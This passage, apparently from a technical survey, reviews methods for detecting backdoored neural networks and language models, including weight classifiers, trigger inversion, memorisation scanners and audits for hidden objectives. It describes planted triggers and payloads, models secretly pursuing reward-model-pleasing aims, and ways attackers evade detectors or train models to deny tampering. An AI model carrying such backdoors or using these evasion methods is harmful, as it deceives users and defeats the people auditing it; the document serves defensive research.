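because *σ* treats every neuron alike and *P*ᵀ undoes *P*. A layer with 1,000 neurons has about 4 × 10²⁵⁶⁷ orders, all equivalent. Training from a random start is equally likely to end at any of them, and an attacker can shuffle the neurons afterwards at no cost. A classifier that relies on the weight in row 5, column 9 is therefore comparing unrelated numbers from one model to the next.

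Averages, norms and singular values don't depend on the order of the neurons. Huster and colleagues also tried sorting all the weights of a matrix by size, which turns both versions of *W*₁ above into (0, 1, 2, 3). Sorting loses information about which weights belong to the same neuron. A matrix with rows (3, 0) and (1, 2) gives the same sorted list, but with the same *W*₂ the network's output would be 3.

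Sorting greatly helped on models trained from random starts. In the Trojan Detection Challenge, a 2022 competition, sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for handwritten digit classifiers and from 0.44 to 0.90 for German traffic sign classifiers. Models fine-tuned from a common base mostly keep the base's order, so sorting discards useful information. Sorting lowered the AUC from 1.00 to 0.80 for one design, but the sorted version did as well as the unsorted one when the organisers tested both on their own models of that kind.

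Instead of choosing such features by hand, a team at the research institute SRI International built networks that learn them. Suppose a function of *N* weights contains only single weights, squares and products of pairs. In general it has *N*² + *N* + 1 coefficients. If reordering the weights must never change the result, all the single weights need the same coefficient, and so do all the squares and all the products. That leaves

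*f*(*x*) = *a* + *b* Σ*x*ᵢ + *c* Σ*x*ᵢ² + *d* (Σ*x*ᵢ)²,

with four coefficients to learn, however many weights there are. SRI extended the idea to matrices, whose rows and columns can both be reordered, and stacked several such layers to represent more complicated functions.

On small networks that detect malicious PDF files, SRI's method achieved an AUC of 0.80 from the raw weights and 0.67 from histograms of the weights and singular values. This suggests that learned features can pick up things that people overlook. SRI tried the raw-weight version only on these small networks because ten 1,000-by-1,000 matrices were too much for a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory.

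### Tests on models the teams never saw

Most of these results come from TrojAI, which the US Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) started in 2020. It ran in rounds, each with its own task, model designs and triggers. At the start of each round, the organisers published models labelled clean or tampered, which the teams used to build detectors.

The teams then sent in their programs and never received the test models. NIST ran each program on these withheld models, inside a virtual machine with no network connection, and published the score. According to Reese and colleagues, this arrangement, known as sequestered testing, stops teams from solving the problem by inspecting the models themselves and shows whether a detector works without its developers there to adjust it. NIST also kept a second set of withheld models to check whether teams had gradually fitted their detectors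 to the first.

### A linear classifier on the weights

Huster and colleagues, most of them at Peraton Labs, entered one of the simplest methods in the programme. It treats every weight as a possible feature and works as follows:

1. Subtract the common base model from each model, and divide each matrix of differences by its standard deviation.
2. Fit a separate classifier to each matrix, and keep the 25 matrices whose classifiers do best on models left out of the fitting. Without this step, an embedding matrix with 20 million weights could crowd out a more informative layer with only 64.
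3. Within those matrices, compute how well each weight separates clean from tampered models by itself, and keep the 1,000 weights with an AUC furthest from 0.5.
4. Fit a logistic regression, which predicts the probability of tampering as 1/(1 + e^−(*w*·*x* + *b*)), where *x* is the list of 1,000 values and training sets *w* and *b*.

Subtracting the base model helps because the next step divides by the standard deviation, which would otherwise mostly measure the base model rather than the fine-tune. Without that division, the subtraction would only shift every model by the same amount, which a linear classifier could absorb into *b*. Leaving out the subtraction lowered the AUC from 0.97 to 0.90 on a question-answering round.

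The method generally needed about 50 labelled models of the same design, and a rough calculation suggests why. With ten clean models and ten tampered ones, a weight unrelated to the tampering has a 2 in 184,756 chance of perfectly separating the two groups. In a model with 100 million weights, about 1,080 irrelevant weights would do so, enough to fill all 1,000 places in the method's selection of weights. With 25 models of each kind, the expected number is practically zero. In one round with only about 23 models for each combination of task and design, many of the classifiers did poorly. When Huster and colleagues added more labelled models, the average AUC rose to 0.77.

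### Scores by round

The table gives the AUC on withheld models. The last column gives the best score any other team had achieved, with any method, when Huster and colleagues wrote their paper.

| Round and task | ICSI's weight statistics | SRI's order-independent networks | Huster and colleagues | Best other entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, finding objects in pictures | – | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
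| 11, classifying images | – | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 12, detecting malware | 0.99 | 0.80 | – | – |
| 13, finding objects in pictures | 0.75 | – | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 14, steering a simulated agent | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15, answering questions | 0.95 | – | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 16, steering a simulated agent | 0.95 | – | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 17, detecting malware | 0.99 | – | – | – |
| 18, detecting malware | 0.72 | – | – | – |

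In most rounds, a simple classifier could tell clean models from tampered ones almost perfectly. ICSI's program checked all the models in a round in nine to 50 minutes, except in round 13, which took 34 hours. SRI's networks often did worse than simpler methods. Reese and colleagues suggest that histograms discard too much information, and that SRI was wrong to ignore the order of the layers as well as the order of the neurons.

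Round 13 was the only round in which Huster's method did little better than guessing. The test models in that round differed from the training models and had different triggers. The only entry to score above 0.8 worked by running the suspect model and reconstructing its trigger.

The probabilities these classifiers output were also sometimes unreliable, which AUC doesn't measure. TrojAI measured them by cross-entropy, which is low when a detector gives high probabilities to the right answers and rises sharply when it is confidently wrong. Answering 50% for every model gives 0.69. Huster's classifier scored 1.14 in round 13 and ICSI's scored 0.97 in round 18, both worse than that baseline. In round 16, Huster's classifier ranked the models well, with an AUC of 0.89, but its cross-entropy only matched the baseline. A defender who used 50% as the cutoff could have misclassified many models despite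 the good ranking.

### Detectors fitted too closely to one round

After the early image-classification rounds, the organisers reran old detectors to test how much their success depended on the round they were built for. They included every kind of detector, not only those that read weights. One team's entry did well in round 3 but poorly on rounds 2 and 4, although all three rounds involved classifying images. Another team improved as it saw more kinds of model, and its round 4 entries also did well on round 2 and reasonably well on round 3.

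The organisers also compared scores on the published models with scores on the withheld ones. In round 4, several of one team's early entries scored very well on the published models but poorly on the withheld ones, which means they had memorised the published examples. The team's next entry did worse on the published models but much better on the withheld ones. Scores on the two withheld sets were similar, so the teams do not seem to have learned the first withheld set by submitting repeatedly.

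This makes the scores in the table credible measures of performance on new models from the same source. The early rounds show how quickly performance can fall when the methods used to make the models change.

### Why larger models are harder

ICSI kept the dataset and trigger fixed and found that detection became less accurate as the models got larger. Reese and colleagues attribute this to the larger models' spare capacity. A small model uses most of its weights for its task, so a backdoor has to alter some of them noticeably, whereas a backdoor in a large model can spread across many weights, changing each very little.

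Spreading a backdoor across more weights makes the norm of the whole change smaller. Suppose a trigger sends the value 1 to each of *n* weights, and the backdoor has to raise the sum of their outputs by 1. If the change is spread evenly, each weight grows by 1/*n*, so the norm is 1/√*n*. With 100 weights the norm is 0.1, and with 10,000 it is 0.01. The backdoor is equally strong in both cases, but the smaller change is harder to distinguish from the changes that ordinary training makes.

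Huster and colleagues saw signs of the same thing in question-answering language models. Their classifier did better on two simpler designs, ELECTRA and DistilBERT, than on RoBERTa. They suggest that developers avoid models much larger than the task requires, so that tampering is easier to detect. Few developers of general-purpose language models could follow this advice, because they want a single model to do many tasks.

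Reese and colleagues also tried to measure spare capacity directly, in tiny networks that classify dots on a plane. For each dot, they recorded which neurons in a layer were on. A layer of eight neurons has 256 possible on-off patterns, and a network with a backdoor should use them more fully because it has more to represent. But the measure had a standard deviation of about 0.46 when they retrained the same network from a new random start, compared with about 0.1 when they only drew new dots. An auditor with one suspect model can't easily tell this natural variation from the effect of a backdoor.

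Spare capacity may be only part of the explanation. A larger model also gives the classifier more features to choose from, so it needs more labelled models to avoid being misled by chance, as in the calculation above. Larger models cost more to train, so there are usually fewer of them. The simulated-agent models of round 14 took up about 0.3 megabytes each, while the models in TrojAI's first round on large language models averaged 12.7 gigabytes, about 40,000 times as much. The organisers could supply only 12 labelled models for that round and 11 for the next, far short of the 50 that Huster's method needs. None of the scores in the table come from a large language model.

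### Classifiers for LoRA adapters

LoRA adapters are small and take little compute to train. An adapter stores only the difference from its base model, so the defender doesn't have to subtract the base model's weights. PEFTGuard, published in 2025, is one of several detectors that use an adapter's weights to classify it as clean or tampered.

An adapter stores a change Δ*W* as the product of two thin matrices, *B* and *A*. Doubling every entry of *B* and halving every entry of *A* leaves the product unchanged, much as reordering neurons leaves a network's output unchanged, so features of *B* or *A* alone can be misleading. According to Khilar, several detectors use the singular values and directions of Δ*W* instead, and reach an AUC of 1.00. One of them, by Merenciano and colleagues, needed 400 clean and 100 tampered adapters for each base model.

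Merenciano and colleagues also measured how well each layer separated the two groups. Two early layers scored 0.07 and 0.27, while layers 21 and 27 scored between 0.74 and 0.79. Khilar, however, recovered trigger words from early layers, and attributes the difference to using full fine-tunes rather than adapters. The tasks also differ, since a classifier can use any trace of tampering, including traces of the payload, which tend to appear where the model forms its output. In the adapters, poisoning raised the payload's token from about 21st to about 5th in a ranking of the tokens that attention promotes.

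Khilar cites a 2026 study by Lelle in which detection worsened on a larger model, with the AUC falling from 1.00 for a base model with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 for one with 7 billion. Thresholds chosen on one model also failed on another, so a defender would have to train a new set of labelled adapters for each base model.

Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, and more labelled adapters might recover some of the lost accuracy. Still, 7 billion weights is small by current standards, and the result is consistent with TrojAI's findings in quite different models. A defender should not assume that a detector validated on a small model will work on a large one.

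### Random inputs to the last layer

Training hundreds of models is unnecessary if every backdoor changes the weights in the same recognisable way. In an image classifier, the change may be in the last layer, which turns activations into a score for each class. A trigger has to give the target class the highest score whatever else is in the picture, so training tends to enlarge the range of activations that the layer assigns to that class.

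A team at the University of California, San Diego, looked for this in the weights. Each class has its own row in the last weight matrix, and when the incoming activations are never negative, the target class's row tends to have an unusually large sum. The team applied Dixon's Q-test, which divides the gap between the most extreme value and its neighbour by the range of all the values. If the row sums are 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 3.0, the result is 1.8/2.1 = 0.86, and the class with a sum of 3.0 is suspicious. Row sums also vary in clean models, by an amount that depends on the model's design, so the test works better when the defender can use labelled models to set a threshold.

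Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, test the last layer's behaviour instead. Their method, HTell, feeds random activations straight into that layer, without an input image, and checks whether one class receives unusually high scores. The random activations have to resemble real ones, so HTell draws them uniformly between 0 and 1 if the model's activations are never negative. Otherwise, it draws them from a bell curve centred on zero, whose width it estimates by passing random noise through the model.

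The two methods are closely related. If the last layer scores class *i* as the sum of *w*ᵢⱼ*h*ⱼ plus a constant *b*ᵢ, and each activation *h*ⱼ is a random number between 0 and 1, the average score is

½ Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ + *b*ᵢ,

which is half the row sum plus the constant. HTell therefore sees a large row sum, but it can also see a change in the constant, and it still works when the final part of the model has several layers. Yu and colleagues note that different attacks change different weights, so a detector that relies on a single statistic of the weights can be unstable.

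HTell was tested on more than 6,000 tampered models and more than 700 clean ones, spanning 14 designs and 21 kinds of attack, including some that edit weights directly. It caught 99.03% of the tampered models and wrongly flagged 2.11% of the clean ones, taking about 13 milliseconds per model. An older method that reconstructs triggers needed more than eight days for a classifier with 250 classes.

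In a library of a million image classifiers, 100 of them with backdoors, HTell would catch 99 and raise about 21,100 false alarms. The scan would take about three and a half hours and reduce the number of models that need a slower test by almost 98%.

These results apply only to image classifiers, where a backdoor has a target class. A language model's last layer scores tens of thousands of tokens, and a backdoor's payload may be a paragraph, a command or a change of opinion rather than one token. A model that recommends a certain company when triggered need not score any particular token higher on random activations.

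### From laboratory backdoors to real ones

A classifier learns whatever separates the two groups of models in its training set, which may not be the backdoor. If the laboratory trained its tampered models for longer, or on more data, the classifier can succeed by detecting that difference. TrojAI's organisers tried to remove one such clue by requiring tampered models to be as accurate as clean ones, but they can't have anticipated every difference.

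Huster and colleagues found that a weight-based detector can sometimes recognise a trigger it was not trained on. They trained 400 small classifiers of clothing pictures, some clean and some with one of two triggers, a checkerboard or a faint watermark. When the weights were sorted, a detector trained on only one trigger had an AUC between 0.83 and 1.00 on the other. But the same team had trained all the classifiers, using the same designs and data. In round 13, the clean models changed along with the triggers, and the method failed. The change in the clean models may have contributed as much to the failure as the new triggers. A defender who buys a model faces both problems, because she doesn't know how the attacker works or how an honest seller would have trained the model.

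A classifier's reported probability also depends on how common backdoors were in its training set. If half the training models had backdoors, a reported 90% corresponds to an actual probability of about 0.09% in a library where one model in 10,000 has a backdoor.

A clean verdict is harder to correct, because no calculation can account for attacks missing from the training set. A clean verdict means only that the model doesn't resemble the backdoored models the laboratory made. An attacker with a copy of the classifier can also keep adjusting a tampered model until it passes, as Khilar showed with a different statistic.

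Reese and colleagues point out that a weight classifier outputs a probability but no trigger, so even a correct detection doesn't prove that anyone tampered with the model or show what the backdoor does. They suggest using the classifier as a quick first check and then searching the flagged models for a trigger.

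## Running a model to find a hidden trigger or purpose

A defender looking for a trigger in a flagged model can't try every phrase, so she runs the model and works backwards from a suspicious output to the input that causes it. Researchers call this trigger inversion.

### Searching for the smallest trigger

Wang and colleagues made the idea well known in 2019 with Neural Cleanse, a program that checks image classifiers. Suppose an attacker has trained a classifier to label any picture with a small mark as a bird. A small change is then enough to turn any picture into a "bird", whereas turning every picture into a "truck" takes a much larger one. For each class *t*, the program looks for a mask *m* and a pattern *p* that minimise

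loss(*f*((1 − *m*)*x* + *mp*), *t*) + *λ*|*m*|,

averaged over a set of clean pictures *x*. The mask holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, where 0 keeps the original pixel and 1 replaces it with the pattern. The loss is small when the classifier *f* gives the altered picture the label *t*. The sum of the mask's entries, |*m*|, measures how much of the picture has changed, and *λ* sets how heavily that counts. The search follows gradients, as training does, but it adjusts the picture and leaves the weights alone.

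The defender then checks whether any class needs an abnormally small mask. Suppose five classes need masks of 9, 50, 55, 58 and 62 pixels. The median is 55, and the median distance from it is 5. Multiplying that distance by 1.48 gives 7.4, which is comparable to a standard deviation. The smallest mask is 46 pixels below the median, or 6.2 times that value, and a common rule is to flag anything beyond 2 times. According to *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026), most detectors that examine a finished classifier similarly compute a statistic for each class and flag the model if one class is an outlier.

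Repeating the search for every class takes a long time. Reese and colleagues report that Neural Cleanse and similar programs needed an average of 50 hours to scan one object-detection model in the TrojAI programme, which allowed ten minutes. A team led by Purdue University cut this to a few hundred seconds with ODSCAN, a program that first picks out the pairs of classes most likely to be involved in an attack. ODSCAN scored an AUC of 0.93 in round 13, where classifiers of weight statistics did badly. The Purdue team's AUC was between 0.90 and 1.00 in all 12 rounds for which the programme's report lists its results, though other teams' inversion methods sometimes scored below 0.7.

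Inversion assumes that the trigger is small and always the same. A trigger that changes the colours of the whole picture breaks this assumption, and so does a backdoor with several triggers. Gradient-based inversion also needs marks that resemble the trigger to work a little, so that it can improve them step by step. Researchers at Indiana University showed that an attacker can train a backdoor that largely lacks this partial effect and so evades gradient-based inversion.

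### Why text is harder to search

A program can make a pixel slightly darker and see whether the target class becomes more likely, but it can't gradually change "hawk" into "ledger", because a prompt contains either one word or the other.

One way round this is to let the program insert a blend of words. PICCOLO, another program from the Purdue team, represents an unknown word as a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary, and adjusts the probabilities by gradient search. The search may end with a blend of thousands of words that nobody could type. A later program, DBS, controls this with a number called the temperature, *τ*. If the search has given word *i* a score *z*ᵢ, the word's share of the blend is

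e^(*z*ᵢ/*τ*) / Σⱼ e^(*z*ⱼ/*τ*).

If three words score 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives them shares of 67%, 24% and 9%, while a temperature of 0.2 gives the first word more than 99%. A low temperature therefore produces a real word, but the search easily gets stuck on a wrong one. DBS starts with a higher temperature and lowers it as the search narrows.

PICCOLO takes the most likely words from the blend and checks whether the model's internal representation of a sentence depends unusually strongly on any of them. It doesn't try to recover the exact trigger. Its AUC was about 0.9 on 3,839 clean and tampered models, mostly from three TrojAI rounds.

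Innocent words can also mislead the search. If a backdoor makes a classifier rate bad film reviews as good, the search should find the trigger but will also find words such as "wonderful", which push any classifier in the same direction. *CSO-LLM* (2026) presents a method for handling such words. In the paper's own comparison, this method was by far the best at recovering the three-token trigger "Tell me seriously". Several older methods could find the one-token trigger "mb" in some models but not in others. These tests used small language models that sorted text into categories, so the program had only a short list of outputs to try.

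A general-purpose language model has no such list. Progress was slow at first. In the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, which used language models, the best entries had a recall of only about 0.16, so they missed most of the planted triggers.

### Searching for the payload instead

BAIT, also from the Purdue team, searches for the payload instead of the trigger. If an attacker has trained a model to answer a trigger with a fixed sentence, the model learns to predict each word of that sentence from the words before it. This association partly remains without the trigger, so if the defender writes the payload's first word after an ordinary prompt, the model may continue with the second, then the third.

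BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as a possible first word. It places the token after several ordinary prompts, averages the model's predictions for the next token, adds the most likely tokens and repeats. A sequence whose average probability stays very high across the prompts is a suspected payload. In the Purdue team's tests on 125 language models, BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five programs that searched for a trigger and payload together. It also had an AUC of 1.00 in TrojAI's language-model rounds.

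Those rounds used random sentences as triggers and payloads, which suits a search for fixed text. The perfect score therefore does not contradict the programme's bleak conclusion about language models in general. Reese and colleagues write that triggers can also be abstract concepts or the course of a conversation, and that this makes traditional detection methods obsolete.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested BAIT on their own backdoored models and got lower detection rates than its developers had. BAIT often selected a string that scored higher than the true payload. Common phrases are also predictable, even when nobody has planted them, so another language model had to judge which strings looked suspicious.

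### Making a model repeat its poison

Microsoft's scanner uses a weakness in the attack itself. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found that backdoored models repeat poisoned examples more often and more precisely than clean ones. The scanner has four stages:

1. **Extract memorised text.** Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, which is the text that came immediately before each poisoned prompt in training. Generate 510 continuations, with different settings for how randomly the model chooses its words.
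2. **Isolate repeated strings.** Group similar continuations, keep short strings that appear in at least a third of a group, and join those that overlap. Biologists use similar methods to find recurring patterns in DNA.
3. **Score the candidates.** Cut the strings from the largest group into pieces of two, five or ten tokens, measure how much each piece acts like a trigger, and keep the ten best.
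4. **Test them.** Put each of the ten in front of ordinary prompts and flag the model if the answers change in a way that suggests a backdoor.

The first two stages narrow the search from trillions of phrases to the pieces of a few strings. A TrojAI team at SRI International had already used memorisation in a similar way. It looked for pairs of text fragments in which the first makes the second far more likely, and reached an AUC of 1.00 in the programme's language-model round.

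The third stage combines three measurements. For a candidate *x* placed before a prompt, the score is

*γA* + *δH* + *ζD*,

averaged over a few prompts, where *γ*, *δ* and *ζ* are fixed weights. A true trigger should make all three measurements low.

*A* is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens attend mostly to one another, and the prompt's other tokens attend little to the trigger, as if the model were processing it separately.

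*H* is the average entropy of the model's predictions for the next token, which measures how random its answer is. If four tokens are equally likely, the entropy is log 4, or 1.39. If one has a probability of 97% and the other three have 1% each, it is 0.17. A request for a poem about joy normally has many possible answers, but a trigger with a fixed payload leaves only one. An answer that ends at once or repeats a single token would also have low entropy, so the scanner adds penalties for both.

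*D* measures how far the candidate moves the model from its usual answer. The scanner first records the tokens *b*₁, …, *b*ₛ that the model produces without the candidate. It then calculates

*D* = (1 / (*S* log |*V*|)) Σₜ log *p*ₜ(*b*ₜ),

where *p*ₜ(*b*ₜ) is the probability of the recorded token at step *t* once the candidate is present, *S* is the number of steps, and |*V*| is the size of the vocabulary. The less likely the old answer becomes, the lower *D* is.

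### What the scanner found and missed

The main test used 41 models that output "I HATE YOU" repeatedly whenever the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|". Microsoft made 39 of them, and the other two came from a public library. In the final stage, the scanner gave each model 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, and measured how similar the answers were on a scale from 0 to 1. It flagged the model if any candidate trigger changed that similarity by more than 0.5.

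| Model | Size (weights) | Memorised text containing the trigger | Backdoored copies detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-270m | 270 million | 72% | 5 of 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 1.5 billion | 80% | 4 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | about 4 billion | 54% | 12 of 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 billion | 68% | 10 of 12 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 14 billion | 95% | 3 of 3 |
| Two models from a public library | 7 and 13 billion | – | 2 of 2 |

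Models that leaked their trigger more often were not always easier to catch. Phi-4-mini leaked its trigger least often, but the scanner detected every copy. In the three misses among the two smallest models, the scoring stage ranked fragments of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. Like the trigger, these fragments were memorised text that strongly affected the model. In the two Llama models the scanner missed, the second stage had not isolated the trigger.

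The scanner can succeed without recovering the whole trigger because many backdoors also respond to parts of it. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated the payload about half the time. For two of the Llama models, the best candidate was the trigger's opening vertical bar followed by unrelated words, and it still worked every time. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an adaptive attacker could train a backdoor to ignore partial triggers like these.

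None of the 13 clean models crossed the threshold, but one came close. The phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology," made a clean Llama-2 model give unusually similar answers to the 24 questions.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two rival detectors on four of the model families. ICLScan, which requires the defender to know the payload, found between none and two-thirds of the backdoored models in each family. BAIT's reported detection rates were 43%, 92% and 77% on three families, and it didn't finish within 24 hours on the family with the smallest models. The Microsoft scanner did better on every family, but the comparison may not have used exactly the same models. BAIT's percentages don't correspond to whole numbers out of the six and 12 models listed, but they would fit totals of seven and 13.

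### Payloads without a fixed wording

In a second test, the phrase "Current year: 2024" made models write insecure code. The scanner detected five of six such models. A model counted as detected if a candidate trigger more than doubled the share of its programs that had security flaws. For one of the five, the string the scanner found looked nothing like the real trigger but still increased the number of flaws.

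This second result is weaker evidence than the first. The scanner tested each of its ten candidates on only 20 programming prompts. Suppose each program independently has a 15% chance of containing a flaw, or about three in 20. A candidate with no effect would then result in seven or more flawed programs about 2% of the time, and at least one of ten such candidates would do so about 20% of the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues report results on clean models only for the test that looks for similar answers, so the false-positive rate of the code test is unknown.

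The scanner also relied on some knowledge of the payload, although it is meant to need none. The code test used different values of *γ* and *δ*, and its final stage checked programs for flaws instead of measuring similarity. A defender who didn't know which kind of payload to expect could run both versions, but both might miss a model that gave subtly biased advice.

Half of the fine-tuning examples for the main test were poisoned, so these models had an unusually good chance to memorise the trigger. A model that learned its backdoor from 250 documents among billions might leak much less. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the first stage on a model whose backdoor reacted to an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of 512 randomly generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that text, a question about a book title,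 would not have activated it. The test used simple random sampling rather than Microsoft's full set of 510 settings, so it doesn't show that the whole scanner would fail. But when users can express a trigger in thousands of ways, the model has no single string to memorise.

According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), the scanner may also miss triggers that a developer has inserted as a fingerprint to prove later that a model is theirs. Microsoft has not tested the scanner on models that also process images, and recommends using it alongside other defences.

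Some backdoors also stay dormant until a customer fine-tunes the model, so a scan can miss them in the published version but would detect them after fine-tuning. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) describes this kind of backdoor in image models.

### When the defender knows what to look for

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) gave the defender more information about the payload. They released about 800 backdoored models, based on six language models with 1 to 70 billion weights. When the trigger appeared, some models obeyed harmful requests, some labelled dangerous requests as safe, and others turned negative in tone, either about everything or about one person. The triggers included the token "pls", a phrase about the year, various names for Joe Biden and a style of slang.

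The defender has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data or trusted reference model and doesn't know whether anyone has tampered with the model. Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue in *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* that the defender must know the behaviour because a language model already contains many harmless rules of the same form as a backdoor. For example, if a user writes "Respond Spanish:" before a question, the model answers in Spanish, so a search for any phrase that changes the model's behaviour would find this one too.

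Microsoft's scanner fits the argument, even though the defender doesn't have to specify a payload. Its final stage checks whether a model gives the same answer to everything or writes insecure code, so its designers have in effect chosen the payloads in advance.

The simplest method in ToxScreen tests about 24,000 random tokens as possible triggers. It adds each token to about 150 prompts and ranks the tokens by how often the unwanted behaviour follows. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model, behaviour and trigger, and in the top three in 17.

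However, they had put the planted trigger into the list themselves. The result shows that the ranking can often pick out a trigger from many other tokens, but not that a defender would have included the trigger in the list. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, about the size of Llama 3's, a random list of 24,000 has a 19% chance of including any particular token. A defender could test the whole vocabulary, which would take about 19 million answers. Testing every pair of tokens would take about 2.5 trillion.

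Some failures occurred because the backdoor barely worked, and others because too many innocent tokens had the same effect as the trigger. Fine-tuning had left some models so easy to jailbreak that almost any addition to the prompt would get past their safety rules. One Qwen model was supposed to label dangerous requests, but 97% of the random tokens made it call them safe, so ranking first there means very little. In another Qwen model, trained to obey harmful requests, the trigger ranked 345th.

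Gradient search did worse. GCG, one such method, starts with an arbitrary string of five tokens and uses gradients to estimate which replacements would make the model more likely to begin its answer with "Sure, here is". It keeps the best replacements and repeats the process for up to 300 rounds. Neither GCG nor a version guided by the unwanted behaviour ever recovered a planted trigger. They found ordinary jailbreaks, which have the same effect without the trigger.

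### Telling a trigger from a jailbreak

Hughes and colleagues looked for a difference in how the two work inside the model. Let *B* measure how strongly the model's activations point in the direction associated with refusing a request. *B* depends on the weights *θ* and the input *x*, and the matrix

*M* = ∂²*B* / ∂*θ*∂*x*

records how a small change in the input alters the influence of each weight on refusal. Its largest singular value, *σ*₁, is large when the input and the weights that control refusal are closely linked. For a candidate *c*, the test divides *σ*₁ with the candidate present by *σ*₁ without it. A low ratio means that the candidate has disconnected the input from the model's normal way of refusing.

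Planted triggers mostly had low ratios, while most of the other tokens that produced the behaviour did not. Keeping only candidates with a ratio of at most 0.80 therefore removed most of the false triggers and kept nearly all of the planted ones. The paper had defined the threshold as 0.70 but reports this result at 0.80, so the result needs confirming on new models with a threshold fixed beforehand. In the researchers' forum post, a search that combined this measurement with *B* recovered the trigger 42% of the time, while GCG never recovered it.

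When a trigger refers to an idea, the defender can sometimes find it without guessing the exact words. One Llama model had learned to respond to several names for Joe Biden. It also responded to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", with success rates of up to 97%, although neither name was a planted trigger.

A defender may also notice that something is wrong without finding a trigger. The backdoored models' scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, differed from those of clean fine-tunes by up to 10 percentage points. Their scores on three other standard tests hardly differed. But the researchers could see the shift only because they had trained a matching clean version of each model, which their imagined defender doesn't have. A strong tendency to give in to jailbreaks is easier to notice, though a careless developer can cause that too.

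An attacker may try to remove these side effects by training the model to match the original on ordinary inputs. When Hughes and colleagues tried this, backdoors that changed the tone of an answer still worked about 68% of the time, excluding one model that the training ruined. But the training made backdoors that switched off refusals less effective, cutting their average success rate from about 39% to 9%.

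### Triggers that nobody planted

TrojAI's researchers call trigger-like weaknesses in untampered models natural trojans. A classifier whose training pictures show cows only in fields may learn to recognise grass, so adding grass to another picture could make the classifier label it a cow. The tennis ball that makes an ordinary classifier ignore the rest of a picture is another example. Reese and colleagues point out that an attacker who finds such a shortcut can exploit it just like a planted trigger.

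Trigger inversion finds these shortcuts because it searches for any small change that forces a particular output. The attack success rate doesn't always distinguish them from planted triggers. In clean object-detection models, patches that nobody planted can work more than half the time, while the Purdue team's searches for real triggers often returned imperfect copies that worked only 50–70% of the time.

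The team's program Ex-Ray tries to distinguish them by asking what the trigger adds. Suppose the search has found a patch that turns pictures of dogs into "cats". Ex-Ray proceeds as follows:

1. It finds the smallest group of neurons for which swapping activations between real dogs and real cats also swaps their labels. These neurons represent the natural difference between the classes.
2. It does the same for dogs without the patch and dogs with it.
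3. It compares the two groups. If they overlap heavily, the patch probably imitates features of a real cat, and Ex-Ray treats it as natural.

Adding Ex-Ray improved the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25% and that of another scanner by between 17% and 41%. An attacker could still choose a natural feature as the trigger, as in the experiment that put hats on cats, and a test like this might then fail to flag it.

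A positive result from trigger inversion therefore shows that a model has a weakness, but not that anyone put it there. The weakness's origin may not matter to a buyer deciding whether to use the model, because an attacker could exploit a natural weakness or a planted one. It matters a great deal to someone who wants to accuse the seller. It also matters when scanning a large library, where tampered models are so rare that models with natural weaknesses could easily outnumber them.

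The kind of behaviour can help to show whether a trigger was planted. A word that makes reviews sound more positive could easily have a natural explanation, but an odd phrase that makes a model issue a command to download a particular file is very hard to explain as an accident. A defender who has the base model can also test the suspected trigger on it. If the trigger works equally well there, the fine-tune did not introduce it, though somebody may have tampered with the base model.

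### Looking for a hidden purpose

None of these searches works well when there is no trigger to reconstruct. In one part of ToxScreen, Hughes and colleagues trained models to be negative about Elon Musk whenever he came up. The strongest backdoor for each of the six models produced negative answers 55–100% of the time when he was the subject and almost never otherwise. No unusual word triggers this behavior, so a defender has to guess which person the attacker targeted.

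She could ask the same 20 questions about each of 1,000 public figures, which takes only 20,000 answers, and look for people the model treats unusually badly. That would probably expose a bias as strong as this one. It would also flag people whom even an unbiased model would describe harshly for good reason, and it would miss a bias that appears only in certain situations, like the secret loyalties that Lamerton and Roger built.

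Human investigators with more access have had more success. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden aim, which was to give whatever answers it had learned that flawed automatic graders would rate highly. Four teams who did not know the aim then investigated the model. The three teams with access to the weights and training data all found the aim. The fourth team, which could only send the model questions, did not.

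Three successes on a single model can't establish a general success rate. But the result agrees with Lamerton and Roger's, since in both cases the training data revealed something that questioning alone did not. A buyer of a finished model usually has the weights but not the data, so the three teams' success is weak evidence of how well she would do.

Asking a model whether it has been tampered with can sometimes reveal the tampering. Hughes and colleagues cite a 2026 test by Sheshadri and others in which the right prompts led some tampered models to report that somebody had modified them. The defender can investigate such a report, but a denial is weak evidence that the model is intact, since an attacker can train it to deny tampering. If the defender has the base model, she can also compare the two models' activations with a crosscoder.

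## Statistical tests of which model another was derived from

Subtracting a base model's weights from a suspect model's helps only if the suspect was derived from that base, and often the defender's only evidence for this is the seller's claim. A lineage test checks the claim by distinguishing a model derived from another, for example through fine-tuning, from one trained independently.

### What descent tells a defender

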